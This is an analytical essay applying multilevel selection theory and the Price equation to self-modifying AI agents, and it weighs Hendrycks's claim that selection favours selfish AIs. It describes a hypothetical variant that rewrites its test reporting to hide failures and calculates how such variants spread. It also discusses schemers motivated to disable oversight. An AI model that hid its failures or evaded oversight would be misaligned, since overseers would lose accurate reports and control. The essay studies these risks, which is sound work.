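# Levels of selection and the goals of self-modifying AI agents

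## How selection can act on agents, lineages and teams at once

Natural selection makes a heritable trait more common when its carriers leave more descendants than others. Biologists mostly study it among single organisms, but it can also act among genes inside one organism, among colonies, and among whole populations. The level of selection is the kind of entity whose differences in success affect which traits become common. Selection can act at several levels at once, and it can favor a trait at one level while working against it at another.

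This theory bears on artificial intelligence because some AI agents now rewrite themselves. A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that edits its own code, instructions or weights, or builds its successor. If a program produces many versions of such an agent and keeps copying the better-scoring ones, the versions form an evolving population. What the agents come to do then depends partly on whether the program compares single versions, lines of descent or teams. A trait that helps an agent may hurt its team, and a trait that helps both may hurt the overseer, the people or institution that the agents should serve and that can allow or refuse their reproduction. Researchers disagree about which level most shapes what self-modifying agents pursue, and much of their disagreement repeats an older one about animals.

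### Lewontin's conditions and the self-modification loop

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to future generations (heredity). Fitness here means only leaving descendants, so a fit individual need not be strong, clever or useful to anyone.

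Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through genes or culture. He also did not require scarcity, since two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's 1985 wording and interprets it as a conditional claim that a population should evolve if it has the three features, whatever it is made of.

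The conditions also don't specify the size of the unit being selected. Lewontin pointed out that if "population" replaces "individual", they describe how one population comes to outnumber others. He gave an example from house mice in which selection acts at three levels at once. Males with one copy of certain mutant genes pass them to far more than half of their sperm, so selection among chromosomes favors the mutant genes. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, so selection among organisms acts against the genes. Where two copies cause sterility, a small population in which every mouse has two copies goes extinct, so selection among populations also acts against them.

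*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI agents as having two parts: a foundation model, which is the trained neural network, and a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. An agent can modify either part of itself, though changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to undo.

The evolutionary version of self-modification is a loop of four steps. A program chooses a parent from an archive of stored variants. The parent edits a copy of its own code. The program tests the resulting child on a set of tasks, then adds it to the archive or drops it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with coding agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. To compare four current methods, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, divided the loop into seven operations: select a parent, run it on tasks,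 analyse what happened, mutate, validate the change (optional), gate (decide on admission) and record.

The editing step supplies the variation that Lewontin's conditions require. Genetic mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas these edits respond to failure. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) describes the procedure in the Darwin Gödel Machine. For a typical edit, a reasoning model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes a general improvement, which a coding agent then implements. Lewontin's conditions don't restrict where variation comes from, so directed edits satisfy them as well as random ones do.

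Agents inherit traits easily because each child starts as a copy of its parent, but the inheritance is imperfect. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen evolved agents with their original ancestors, giving each agent eight attempts at every task. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its ancestor never solved, and failed at some that its ancestor had solved. One became more reliable by 5.2 percentage points overall, yet never solved ten of the tasks its ancestor had solved. Chance explains part of this turnover, since an agent that succeeds one time in eight on average will often fail all eight attempts, but later variants clearly do not inherit every ability of earlier ones.

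Differences in fitness arise at two points, when the loop decides whether to admit a child and when it chooses the next parent. A variant's test score influences both decisions but is not the same as its fitness. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a variant's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, so a prolific variant loses part of its advantage. In some loops, variants can also influence later ones in a way that has no close counterpart in genetics. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a loop in which every tested child leaves a record that can inform later edits, but only some children enter the archive as possible parents, so a variant can affect how its cousins change even if it leaves no descendants in the archive.

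Experiments can test whether the three conditions are enough to change a population of AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) deliberately created these conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered the same arithmetic problem each round. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

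Pilgrim and colleagues ran two markets with the same starting population of agents. One fined wrong answers, and over 25 rounds, averaged across ten runs, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. The other charged agents for each token (a word or piece of a word) they produced and ignored errors, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent. In a control condition, the researchers removed and copied agents at random, which keeps variation and heredity but eliminates systematic differences in fitness. Accuracy drifted from 38 to 67 percent, but the change varied too much across the ten runs to be statistically significant. A separate call to the model rewrote the prompts, so the agents did not edit themselves, but the rest of the process matches that of self-modifying agents.

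### The Price equation

To say how much of a change each level contributes, biologists use an identity that George Price worked out around 1970. Let *z* be the value of some trait in an individual and *w* its relative fitness, that is, its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The change in the average of *z* from one generation to the next is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[w(z′ − z)]

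where *z′* is the average trait value among that individual's offspring, Cov is the covariance (positive when two quantities tend to be high together) and E is the average over the population. The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The other term, transmission, collects whatever happens because offspring differ from their parents. "Offspring" can cover copying as well as birth: *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the equation to agents that inherit by imitation.

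If the individuals live in teams, the selection term splits in two:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each team]

Here *W* and *Z* are the average fitness and average trait value of a team. The between-team term is positive when teams with more of the trait do better than other teams. The within-team term compares each individual only with its own teammates. (Where teams differ in size, larger ones count for more.)

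A small example illustrates the two terms. Call an agent a cooperator if it gives up some of its own offspring to benefit its team, and a cheat if it takes the benefit without giving up any. Consider two teams of ten. Team A has eight cooperators and two cheats, and Team B has two cooperators and eight cheats. A cheat leaves 1 + 5*p* offspring and a cooperator leaves 5*p*, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its team. Offspring are exact copies of their parents.

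| | Team A | Team B | Both teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 4 | 1 | 3.4 on average |
| Offspring of each cheat | 5 | 2 | 2.6 on average |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 32 of 42 (0.76) | 2 of 18 (0.11) | 34 of 60 (0.57) |

The share of cooperators falls within both teams but rises overall, because most cooperators are in Team A, whose agents leave more offspring on average. The mean is 3 offspring per agent across both teams, 4.2 in Team A (1.4 times the overall mean) and 1.8 in Team B (0.6 times). Team A is therefore 0.4 above the mean in relative fitness and 0.3 above it in its share of cooperators, and Team B is below by the same amounts, so the between-team term is 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.120. Within each team, cooperators leave one fewer offspring than other agents, so the covariance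 between cooperation and relative fitness is −(0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 3, which gives a within-team term of −0.053. The two terms add up to +0.067, which is the rise in the cooperators' overall share from 0.50 to 0.57.

Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, objects to the comparison because the classic cases depend on a confounding variable, whereas groups of altruists do well because their members are altruists. The objection holds for Team A, because its members' cooperation directly causes its growth.

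The example leaves out transmission, which matters in a population of self-modifying agents. If the editing step turns one in ten of the cooperators' offspring into cheats, that removes 0.057 from the cooperators' share and leaves a net gain of only 0.010. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, stresses that biological mutations are random and roughly reversible, while an AI system's designs for its successor are strongly directed, so the transmission term could be large, in either direction, in every generation. Pilgrim and colleagues may have seen such an effect in their control condition. With selection switched off, the prompts still tended to grow more elaborate and the answers more accurate, and they could not rule out a bias in how the model rewrites prompts.

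### Why cheats win if teams never re-form

The cooperators' gain in the example does not last. If the two teams keep reproducing by the same rule, growing without limit and never exchanging members, the overall share of cooperators rises to 0.63 and then 0.64 in the next two generations. It then falls to 0.60, 0.53 and 0.45, and is below 0.10 by the tenth generation. By the third generation, Team A's descendants make up 96 percent of all agents. Team A then has almost no other team to outgrow, so the between-team term shrinks towards zero. Within Team A, each cheat still leaves one more offspring than each cooperator, and nothing offsets this advantage.

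Cooperation can last only if something keeps recreating differences between teams, and mixing alone may not do it. With these payoffs, a team's average fitness rises by 4 offspring as its share of cooperators goes from zero to one, but cooperators have 1 fewer offspring than cheats in the same team. Cooperators therefore spread only when more than a fifth of the total variance in the trait lies between teams. The starting teams exceed that threshold, at 36 percent. If the program pooled a large population of offspring and dealt them at random into new teams of ten, only about a tenth of the variance would lie between teams, and cheats would gain from the first generation on. Random dealing lets cooperators spread here only in teams of fewer than five, so larger teams need some process that groups cooperators together.

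Group size and luck matter in the same way in simulations with language models. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a population of agents that repeatedly form groups of 4 or 64 to play games, then tend to copy more successful peers. Each agent plays only four games before its success is compared with that of others. Selection between groups depends partly on the luck of landing in a good group, which more games would average away.

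In *The first major transition*, Koonin (2026) reports a biological model in which groups re-form by chance. Protocells, the hypothetical forerunners of living cells, contain genetic elements, some of which help the protocell while others are parasites that only consume its resources. If the elements copy themselves many times for each division of the protocell, the parasites multiply, the protocells that carry them die out, and empty protocells take over. If the elements copy themselves once per division, protocells with only helpful elements take over instead. Because a dividing protocell splits its contents at random, it occasionally produces a daughter with only helpful elements, whose descendants displace the rest.

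### Teams as settings and teams as parents

Unlike the two teams of ten, Koonin's protocells leave daughter protocells. Biologists use "multilevel selection" for both kinds of case, and much confusion comes from failing to distinguish them.

The literature distinguishes two kinds of multilevel selection, called 1 and 2. In multilevel selection 1, teams affect how many offspring their members leave, and fitness is counted in individuals. A team may dissolve every generation, as the groups of language-model agents do after each game. In multilevel selection 2, a team is fit if it leaves many daughter teams, so fitness is counted in teams. Gardner repeats an example from the philosopher Samir Okasha in which the two counts differ. One group produces twelve individuals in four groups of three, and another produces twelve in three groups of four. They tie in individuals, but the first group is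 ahead in daughter groups, four to three. Gardner thinks that a measure of long-term genetic contribution makes the distinction unnecessary, which is one of several disputes over what the Price split means.

The method in *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects agents individually, although the paper treats a group of agents as the fundamental unit of evolution. In the experiments, a group of two parents pools its logs, code changes and test results, and both parents draw on the pool when they edit themselves. The program ranks candidate parents one at a time, multiplying each agent's score by the square root of a measure of how much its pattern of solved tasks differs from those of its nearest neighbours. It also tests and archives each child separately, and the next pair of parents may come from anywhere in the archive. Groups do not compete with each other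 or produce daughter groups. The group changes the supply of variation, since each edit draws on the experience of two agents, and is at most an environment that helps its members' children score well.

Teams could be parents in this loop only if the archive stored, scored and copied each team as a unit. If the members then lost the ability to reproduce separately, biologists would call this a transition in individuality, the process by which single cells evolved into animals.

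Selection between teams does not guarantee that team members will act for the good of the team. Gardner distinguishes a unit of selection from a unit of adaptation. A group is a unit of selection if some selection acts between groups. It is a unit of adaptation, meaning that it looks designed to maximise its own success, only if there is also no selection within it. Teams A and B are units of selection but not of adaptation, because selection within teams (the −0.053 term) still favours agents that hold back.

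The same analysis applies to lineages, each made up of a variant and all its descendants. The Price split works for any way of sorting individuals into groups, so sorting them by ancestor separates differences in success between lineages from differences within them. The result needs careful interpretation, because lineages can disappear without any selection. In the control condition of Pilgrim and colleagues, where chance alone decided which agents to copy, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived to the last round. In the market that charged for tokens, the average was 1.3, and in eight out of ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder. The difference between the two averages is the evidence of selection, since one lineage taking over would not have been enough on its own.

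### Three accounts of a trait

A trait's effects on a self-modifying agent's number of offspring, on its lineage or team, and on the overseer must therefore be assessed separately. In the two-team example, cooperation reduces the agent's offspring by one and adds to the team's growth. The overseer benefits if the agents cooperate to finish a job, but not if they cooperate to cover up one another's mistakes.

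A variant can rank higher if an edit somewhere in its history changed the reporting code to omit some failed tests from the results the evaluator sees. For example, a variant that passes 50 of 100 tests but omits 10 failures shows 50 passes in 90, or 56 percent. It ranks above a variant that passes 54 and reports every failure.

Hiding failures benefits the individual agent, because a higher score gives it more turns as a parent. Its descendants inherit the reporting code and the same advantage, but the self-modification loop uses recorded failures to plan its edits, so a lineage that erases them leaves the editing step less to repair. That lineage may improve more slowly than an honest one and eventually lose to it. The effect on a team depends on who uses the report. Teammates share the benefit if an evaluator scores the whole team, but they are harmed if they build on work they wrongly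 believe to be sound. In either case, the overseer gets a weaker agent than the score indicates and has less information with which to notice the problem.

Deceiving the overseer differs from cheating within a team, because a variant that hides its failures may still do its full share of the team's work, and a free rider may report honestly.

In Harris's mathematical model of the problem, AI programs design their descendants, while humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. Harris shows that if fitness is the sum of real usefulness and success at deceiving human evaluators, the population evolves both. He suggests that basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, would reduce the risk. The variant with the edited report shows that an objective test suite is not enough to meet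 this standard, because a score is not objective if it passes through code the agent can rewrite.

### From selected behaviour to goals

This arithmetic does not include goals. Harris deliberately leaves out intentions and treats the successor a program designs as a mechanical consequence of the program's code. The loop copies whatever scores well, so two variants that behave identically in every test are equally likely to be copied, regardless of what produces that behaviour. Anyone who claims that selection will give agents a particular goal also needs to show what inside the agents causes the behaviour that spreads.

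*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay mainly about reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever led to reward), defines a motivation as a pattern in the AI's computation that favours actions it expects to lead to some outcome. It identifies three candidates for motivations that would cause their own selection, and each could produce the variant that hides its failed tests. A fitness-seeker wants a high score, or wants to be kept, and hides failures because they lower its chances. A schemer has a different long-term goal and hides failures because it must survive testing to achieve that goal. A kludge is a patchwork of narrow habits that happens to score well. It may hide failures only because its routine for tidying logs deletes lines containing the word "error".

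The follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the difference matters even though all three behave alike in training. Once in use, a schemer that wants long-run power has reason to disable oversight, while a log-tidying routine will keep tidying logs. Testers can sometimes tell motives apart by changing the incentives. In an example from the original essay, developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for some harmful act. An AI that wants reward accepts, while one that wants to stay in use declines because it knows the developers would try to remove the tendency to accept such offers.

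Opinions differ on which candidate to expect. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* regards reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary chain of reasoning, and applies the same argument to other kinds of fitness-seeking. Kludges are more plausible when the tests are few and similar, since a handful of habits can then cover all of them, and less plausible when new kinds of test keep arriving.

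The market experiment shows why it is risky to infer agents' goals from their behaviour. In the market that charged for tokens, selection cut average use from 309 to 160 per problem, although no agent knew that using fewer tokens paid. Pilgrim and colleagues had never told the agents the payment rule, and gave them no feedback and no memory between rounds. Accuracy also collapsed, which benefited nobody, although no rule put a price on it. Agents that wrote less also calculated worse, and the correlation between tokens and accuracy across all 1,751 agents was 0.82.

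What selection can do to a goal also depends on where the goal could reside. In loops that edit only the scaffold, every variant runs on the same frozen model and so shares any motives the model acquired in its original training. Selection can't change those motives, because they don't vary, but it can spread instructions, tools and reporting code that bring them out or hold them back.

The follow-up essay identifies a larger gap in the behavioural account, which leaves out reflection, the process by which an AI considers and revises its own motives. The essay acknowledges that reflection might be the dominant cause of what AIs end up wanting. This gap is hard to ignore for agents that rewrite themselves, because they can reflect on their motives and revise them during the editing step. An agent that deliberately changed its aims while editing would alter the population through the transmission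 term of the Price equation, before any test had compared it with its rivals.

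## The view that selection among single agents favours selfish ones

An aim that an agent writes into its successor becomes common only if the loop keeps selecting variants that have it. Many evolutionary biologists expect competition among individuals to determine which traits last. They argue that a trait that helps a group at its carrier's expense tends to disappear, because individuals without it enjoy the same benefits and leave more offspring. This became the dominant view in biology after a dispute in the 1960s over whether animals limit their own breeding. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used similar reasoning to warn about AI.

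### Restraint for the good of the group

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animal populations evolve to avoid using up their food. He thought that animals breed less when their numbers are high, and that much of their social behaviour exists to regulate population size. Groups that show this restraint survive, while groups without it run out of food and starve. According to *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a series of essays by the biologist David Sloan Wilson published by Prosocial World, Wynne-Edwards recognised that less prudent members of a restrained group could exploit the restraint of the others. But he thought that selection between groups was a much stronger force.

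The biologist George Williams took the opposite position in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, quotes the book's thesis that "group-related adaptations do not, in fact, exist". Williams looked for an individual advantage behind each apparent sacrifice. Suppose a bird can lay eight small eggs, of which a quarter survive, or four large ones, of which three-quarters survive. It will have three surviving young if it lays four eggs and only two if it lays eight, so its own reproductive advantage explains the smaller clutch without any benefit to the group. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, credits Williams with showing that real cases of apparent restraint closely match what is best for the individual's own reproduction.

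*Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012), a post on a blog about the history of ecology, dismisses Williams's case as advocacy that mixes appeals to simplicity with just-so stories of its own. The complaint is partly fair, because showing that selection among individuals can explain the facts makes a group explanation unnecessary but doesn't show how strong selection between groups is. John Maynard Smith had tried to measure that strength two years before Williams made his case.

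### The haystack model

Maynard Smith (1964), in *Group Selection and Kin Selection*, a three-page letter to *Nature*, imagined a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. One gene comes in two versions, aggressive and docile. The model repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. A single fertilised female founds each haystack. She carries two copies of the gene and her mate has contributed two more.
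2. Her descendants breed in isolation for several generations. If even one of the four founding copies is aggressive, the aggressive version completely replaces the docile one.
3. A haystack with four docile founding copies stays docile and produces more mice than the others.
4. All the mice leave, mate at random across the whole population, and found new haystacks.

Aggression therefore wins inside every mixed haystack, while docile haystacks outproduce the rest. A short calculation gives the outcome. After one cycle, every mouse that leaves a haystack has either two docile copies or two aggressive ones. Let *p* be the share of docile mice among them, and let a docile haystack produce *K* mice for each one that an aggressive haystack produces. Both founders are docile in a fraction *p*² of the new haystacks, so the docile share after the next cycle is

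p′ = Kp² / (Kp² + 1 − p²)

This is larger than *p* only if *K* is greater than 1 + 1/*p*. Docile haystacks must therefore be more than twice as productive for docility to spread, even when almost every mouse is docile. If they are three times as productive, a docile share of 60 percent rises to 63 percent in one cycle, but a share of 40 percent falls to 36. At 1 percent, docility could spread only if docile haystacks were more than 101 times as productive, because docile mice would hardly ever meet docile mates. *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks* (Taylor and Wilson, 1988) likewise summarises the original result as requiring altruism to have a twofold advantage and to be common already. Mating between siblings inside the haystack would make it easier for docility to spread, since docile females would then find docile mates.

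Maynard Smith thought his haystack model gave group selection a good chance. It meets the three conditions he considered necessary, which *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* quotes: groups must be isolated for a time, one or a few founders must start them, and a group that exhausts its food must not immediately invade neighbouring groups that have shown restraint. Gregory Pollock objected in 1989 that Wynne-Edwards had written about continuously distributed populations, not sealed groups. This defends Wynne-Edwards against a misreading, but it leaves his theory without a barrier to keep cheats out.

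The assumption that held up worst is the total replacement in step 2. Pollock pointed out that it makes it almost impossible for group selection to preserve altruism, since groups with cheats would have to die out as fast as mutation produced new cheats. David Sloan Wilson relaxed the assumption in 1987 by letting the costs and benefits of altruism determine how fast altruists decline. In his illustration in the Prosocial World series, a haystack that starts with one altruistic copy in four might still have 8 percent altruistic copies after ten generations, and might produce 40 percent more mice than a wholly selfish one. Wilson found that altruism can spread even when it starts out rare, given reasonable costs and benefits.

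Taylor and Wilson used Hamilton's rule to calculate how large the benefit must be for altruism to spread. Under the rule, the benefit multiplied by the relatedness of the two animals must exceed the cost. With families of five and two generations per haystack, the benefit must be about 1.8 times the cost, or 1.4 times if half the females mate before leaving. Longer isolation reduces the benefit required. In groups that stay at twenty members, relatedness rises from 0.50 after one generation to 0.77 after twenty and 0.96 after eighty, because chance makes the members of each group more and more alike. But these figures assume very weak selection. Under strong selection, as in Maynard Smith's version, long isolation gives cheats time to eliminate everyone else.

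Selection can hardly ever favour altruism if every group grows to the same maximum size. Taylor and Wilson note that helping a neighbour then cannot increase the number of animals that leave the group, and only changes whose descendants they are. A program that gave every team of AI agents the same number of places in its archive would create much the same condition.

The haystack model is therefore a result about fast selection within groups, and it doesn't prove that selection at the lowest level always prevails. Even Gardner, whom Wilson counts among the harshest critics of multilevel selection theory, told *Nature* that everyone agrees group selection occurs. Others still regard the 1960s verdict against group selection as a triumph. In *On the False Allure of Group Selection*, Tooby (2023) calls the rebuilding of the field around selection on genes "the most important advance in evolutionary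 biology since Darwin". He thinks it rescued biology and neighbouring fields from ideas such as the anthropologist Marvin Harris's claim that warfare and male supremacy were forms of population control that spread because they helped groups.

### Yudkowsky's warning

Yudkowsky thinks the early group selectionists went wrong before doing any mathematics, by starting with an attractive picture of predators sparing their prey and then searching for a mechanism that would produce it. He accepts that such a mechanism is possible but thinks its requirements are too strict for most of nature. In one simulation he cites, altruists and selfish individuals coexist when altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3 percent, purely altruistic groups are twice as fit as purely selfish ones, groups have 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace a fifth of the dead. The altruists disappear if the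 groups have 50 members or if the reduction in fitness is 6 percent.

Yudkowsky cites as evidence an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected laboratory populations of insects for low numbers of adults. By Yudkowsky's account, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, rather than to breed less. He argues that anyone who had calmly asked what would keep numbers down should have thought of cannibalism long before voluntary restraint.

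The insects in the experiment changed in response to selection between groups, which is evidence against the view that such selection is powerless. The experiment also supports the warning that selection for a desired result can favour an ugly way of achieving it. Yudkowsky also accepts that the theory of group selection later revived in a more careful form, and that evolved ways of punishing cheats "change the game entirely".

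### Hendrycks's argument about AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolutionary forces could give the most influential future AI agents selfish tendencies. He begins by arguing that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because companies, armies and private users will want different ones. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and data even when they train a system from scratch. People will also copy some agents more than others.

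The next premise is that some traits that get an AI copied are bad for people. An AI that only appears useful can attract as many customers as one that is useful. A company is more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily switch off. An AI that gains money and influence may serve its owner better, and so spread further.

Hendrycks then argues that people will struggle to remove these traits. A developer who makes an AI less selfish may also make it less competitive, and somebody else can build the more selfish version. Tests may miss these traits, just as emissions tests missed the Volkswagen software that made cars run cleanly only while being tested. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people with such tendencies behave well when they expect punishment. Hendrycks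 concludes that competition will often dictate what developers select. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject this because they think humans can direct AI evolution as breeders do.

Hendrycks also makes a prediction specific to self-modifying agents. An AI that can edit its code may be able to edit its values, and some AIs could edit themselves to value their own fitness directly. He expects these to outcompete AIs that value anything else, and calls the result fitness convergence. This prediction needs more than the earlier premises, because selection doesn't favour one motive over another when both produce the same behaviour. Valuing fitness gives an agent an advantage only if it leads to behaviour that gets the agent copied more than one that values, say, solving problems.

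Hendrycks considers several ways in which natural selection produces cooperation, and doubts that they would protect people:

- Reciprocity depends on each side having something to offer. Hendrycks expects AIs far more capable than humans to gain little from helping them, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. A reputation for helpfulness would matter among AIs for as long as they could help one another.
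- Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AIs will resemble one another much more than they resemble people. Hendrycks observes that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that people would not want AIs to treat them as they treat cows. (He states the mathematical condition backwards: the ratio of cost to benefit has to be below relatedness, not above it. The correct version supports his conclusion equally well.)
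- Group selection could favour AIs that cooperate with their group, but groups made up only of AIs would outcompete mixed ones once humans added nothing. It also encourages hostility between groups, as with chimpanzees that help members of their own troop and attack others.

The reciprocity argument applies to a future in which humans have lost their bargaining power. In current self-modification loops, the overseer supplies the computing power and can stop the program, so agents that serve it can still be copied in return. The arguments about kinship and groups are harder to answer, because they would apply even if AIs became very good at cooperating. Hendrycks puts more hope in well-designed incentives, artificial consciences and institutions that restrain selfish agents.

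### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's information, often at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke does this without any concept of an ant, and an AI that takes over a person's job may likewise have no concept of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) defines selfish traits more narrowly, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret.

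A selfish motive can reduce evolutionary success. An agent that cared only about its own survival might refuse to build a successor and so leave no descendants. Hendrycks similarly says that an agent may do better by giving resources to its offspring or by sacrificing itself for similar agents.

Hendrycks also counts an AI as selfish if it is altruistic towards other AIs but not towards humans. He compares it to a worker bee that dies defending the hive, which is altruistic as an individual but helps to spread the information it shares with its relatives. This makes his argument different from that of Williams and Maynard Smith. If selection at the lowest level always prevailed, AIs would cheat one another too, and would find it hard to maintain a coalition against humans. Hendrycks's worry that AIs will favour their own kind depends on AIs cooperating successfully. Both could happen in the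 same world, with near-identical copies working together and unrelated agents competing, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Parasites in Tierra

Selfish behaviour evolved in Tierra, a virtual computer that the biologist Thomas Ray filled with self-copying programs, even though the programs had no motives. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray 1991) describes runs that each started with a single ancestor of 80 instructions in a memory that could hold about 60,000. The ancestor found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved space for a daughter and copied itself there. Programs competed for memory and processor time. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, the system began to delete programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Random changes to the code produced variation.

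Ray describes how a change of one bit could create a parasite. Short patterns of instructions mark places in a program, and the change turned the pattern at the start of the copying procedure into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced a daughter without the copying procedure. The daughter could not reproduce on its own. However, Tierra let programs read and run one another's code, though not overwrite it, so this parasite could copy itself by running the copying procedure of a complete program close enough in memory.

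Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They did not harm their hosts directly but competed with them for space, and they had an advantage in an environment that favoured small programs. As parasites spread, hosts became scarce. Most parasites then could not find a copying procedure and died, and the hosts recovered.

Ray then saw an arms race. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites, and 51-instruction parasites evolved that could get around the resistance. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Cooperation then evolved among these relatives, as Hamilton's rule would suggest. The cooperators were 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to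 similar neighbours, with each passing control to the next. Finally, 27-instruction cheats invaded by settling between these neighbours and seizing control as it passed.

### Do selfish agents spread, or whatever gets copied?

Tierra supports the claim that exploitation can evolve without design or intent, but how much exploitation helped a program depended on the system's rules. The runs with many parasites had rules that favoured small programs. When Ray allocated processor time so that size gave no advantage, the long runs eventually moved to programs of about 400 to 800 instructions. Selection also made programs better at copying themselves. *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* reports programs that became 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours. Parasites did not always damage the wider community. In one experiment, twenty sizes of host program competed, and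 only eight remained after 30 million instructions. When Ray repeated the experiment with a parasite present, sixteen sizes survived, including the parasite.

Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology supports the same conclusion. Web browsers vary, inherit code and spread at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. Chrome spread its information at Internet Explorer's expense when it displaced it, but it did so largely by serving users with a browser that was faster, more secure and more compatible with modern websites.

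Lewontin's conditions therefore establish only that whatever gets copied more becomes more common. If "selfish" means good at getting copied, then selection favours selfish agents almost by definition, but this does not show that they are dangerous. If "selfish" means harmful to people, the argument also has to assume that agents get copied more by harming or deceiving people than by serving them. Hendrycks gives plausible reasons to expect this in some markets, especially where buyers can't tell whether an agent is useful or only appears to be. These reasons are mostly analogies and imagined cases, and they do not show how often deception would beat honest competence. The assumption is most plausible where an agent can easily influence its own evaluation.

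### What the view predicts for a variant that hides failures

A variant that can edit its own test report is in that position. In the earlier example, leaving 10 failures out of its report raised a variant's score from 50 to 56 percent. If variants are chosen as parents in proportion to their reported scores, it will have 11 percent more children than an otherwise identical honest variant. If the children inherit the edit and nothing else changes, variants that hide failures will grow from 1 percent of the population to half in about 44 generations. They could take over in a single generation if the loop bred only from the top scorer.

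On this view, the immediate gain should far outweigh any slower improvement in the variant's lineage. Rewarding honest teams would not necessarily help. If the program still copied agents by their individual scores, those that hid failures would become more common within each team, as aggressive mice did within each haystack. Penalising omissions that an evaluator catches would favour variants that hide only what the evaluator doesn't recheck. If an outside program recorded every result, however, the edit would bring no advantage, and the view would give no reason to expect it to spread. If honest reporting kept its share over many generations in a loop where variants could profitably edit their own reports, that would be evidence against the view.

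## The view that lineages matter more than single agents

That forecast for the variant that hides failures is based on its number of children, on the assumption that they will do as well as their parent. The assumption can fail over longer periods, because an agent that passes many tests may write poor successors and so have many children but few great-grandchildren. Some researchers therefore expect selection between lineages to determine what self-modifying agents become. Harris has worked out the mathematics of this idea, a group in Saudi Arabia has built a self-modification loop based on it, and biologists have observed selection between lineages changing how bacteria evolve.

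### Good solvers and good parents

An agent's score measures how well it solves tasks. Its success as a parent also depends on how well it edits code and how easy its own code is to edit. One variant might gain two points from special cases that later edits keep breaking. Another might score lower but have clear logs and separate tools that its descendants can build on.

Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". Harris illustrates it with a landscape where each position is a genotype and its height is that genotype's fitness. Offspring land a short random distance from their parents. With two mutating traits, his formula implies that a population on a peak of height 2, no wider than a typical mutation, multiplies by only 0.76 per generation, because most offspring fall off the peak. A population on a peak of height 1.5 that is ten times as wide multiplies by 1.36, so it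 outcompetes the first.

The direct evidence from AI agents is weaker. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues formed four pools of four evolved agents and had every agent produce children by the same procedure. In no pool did the parent with the highest score have the children that improved most. But improvement was measured against the parent's own score, so the children of high scorers had less room to improve. And if score and improvement were unrelated, this result would still occur about 32 percent of the time. It counts against a strong link between the two, but it doesn't show that high scorers make bad parents.

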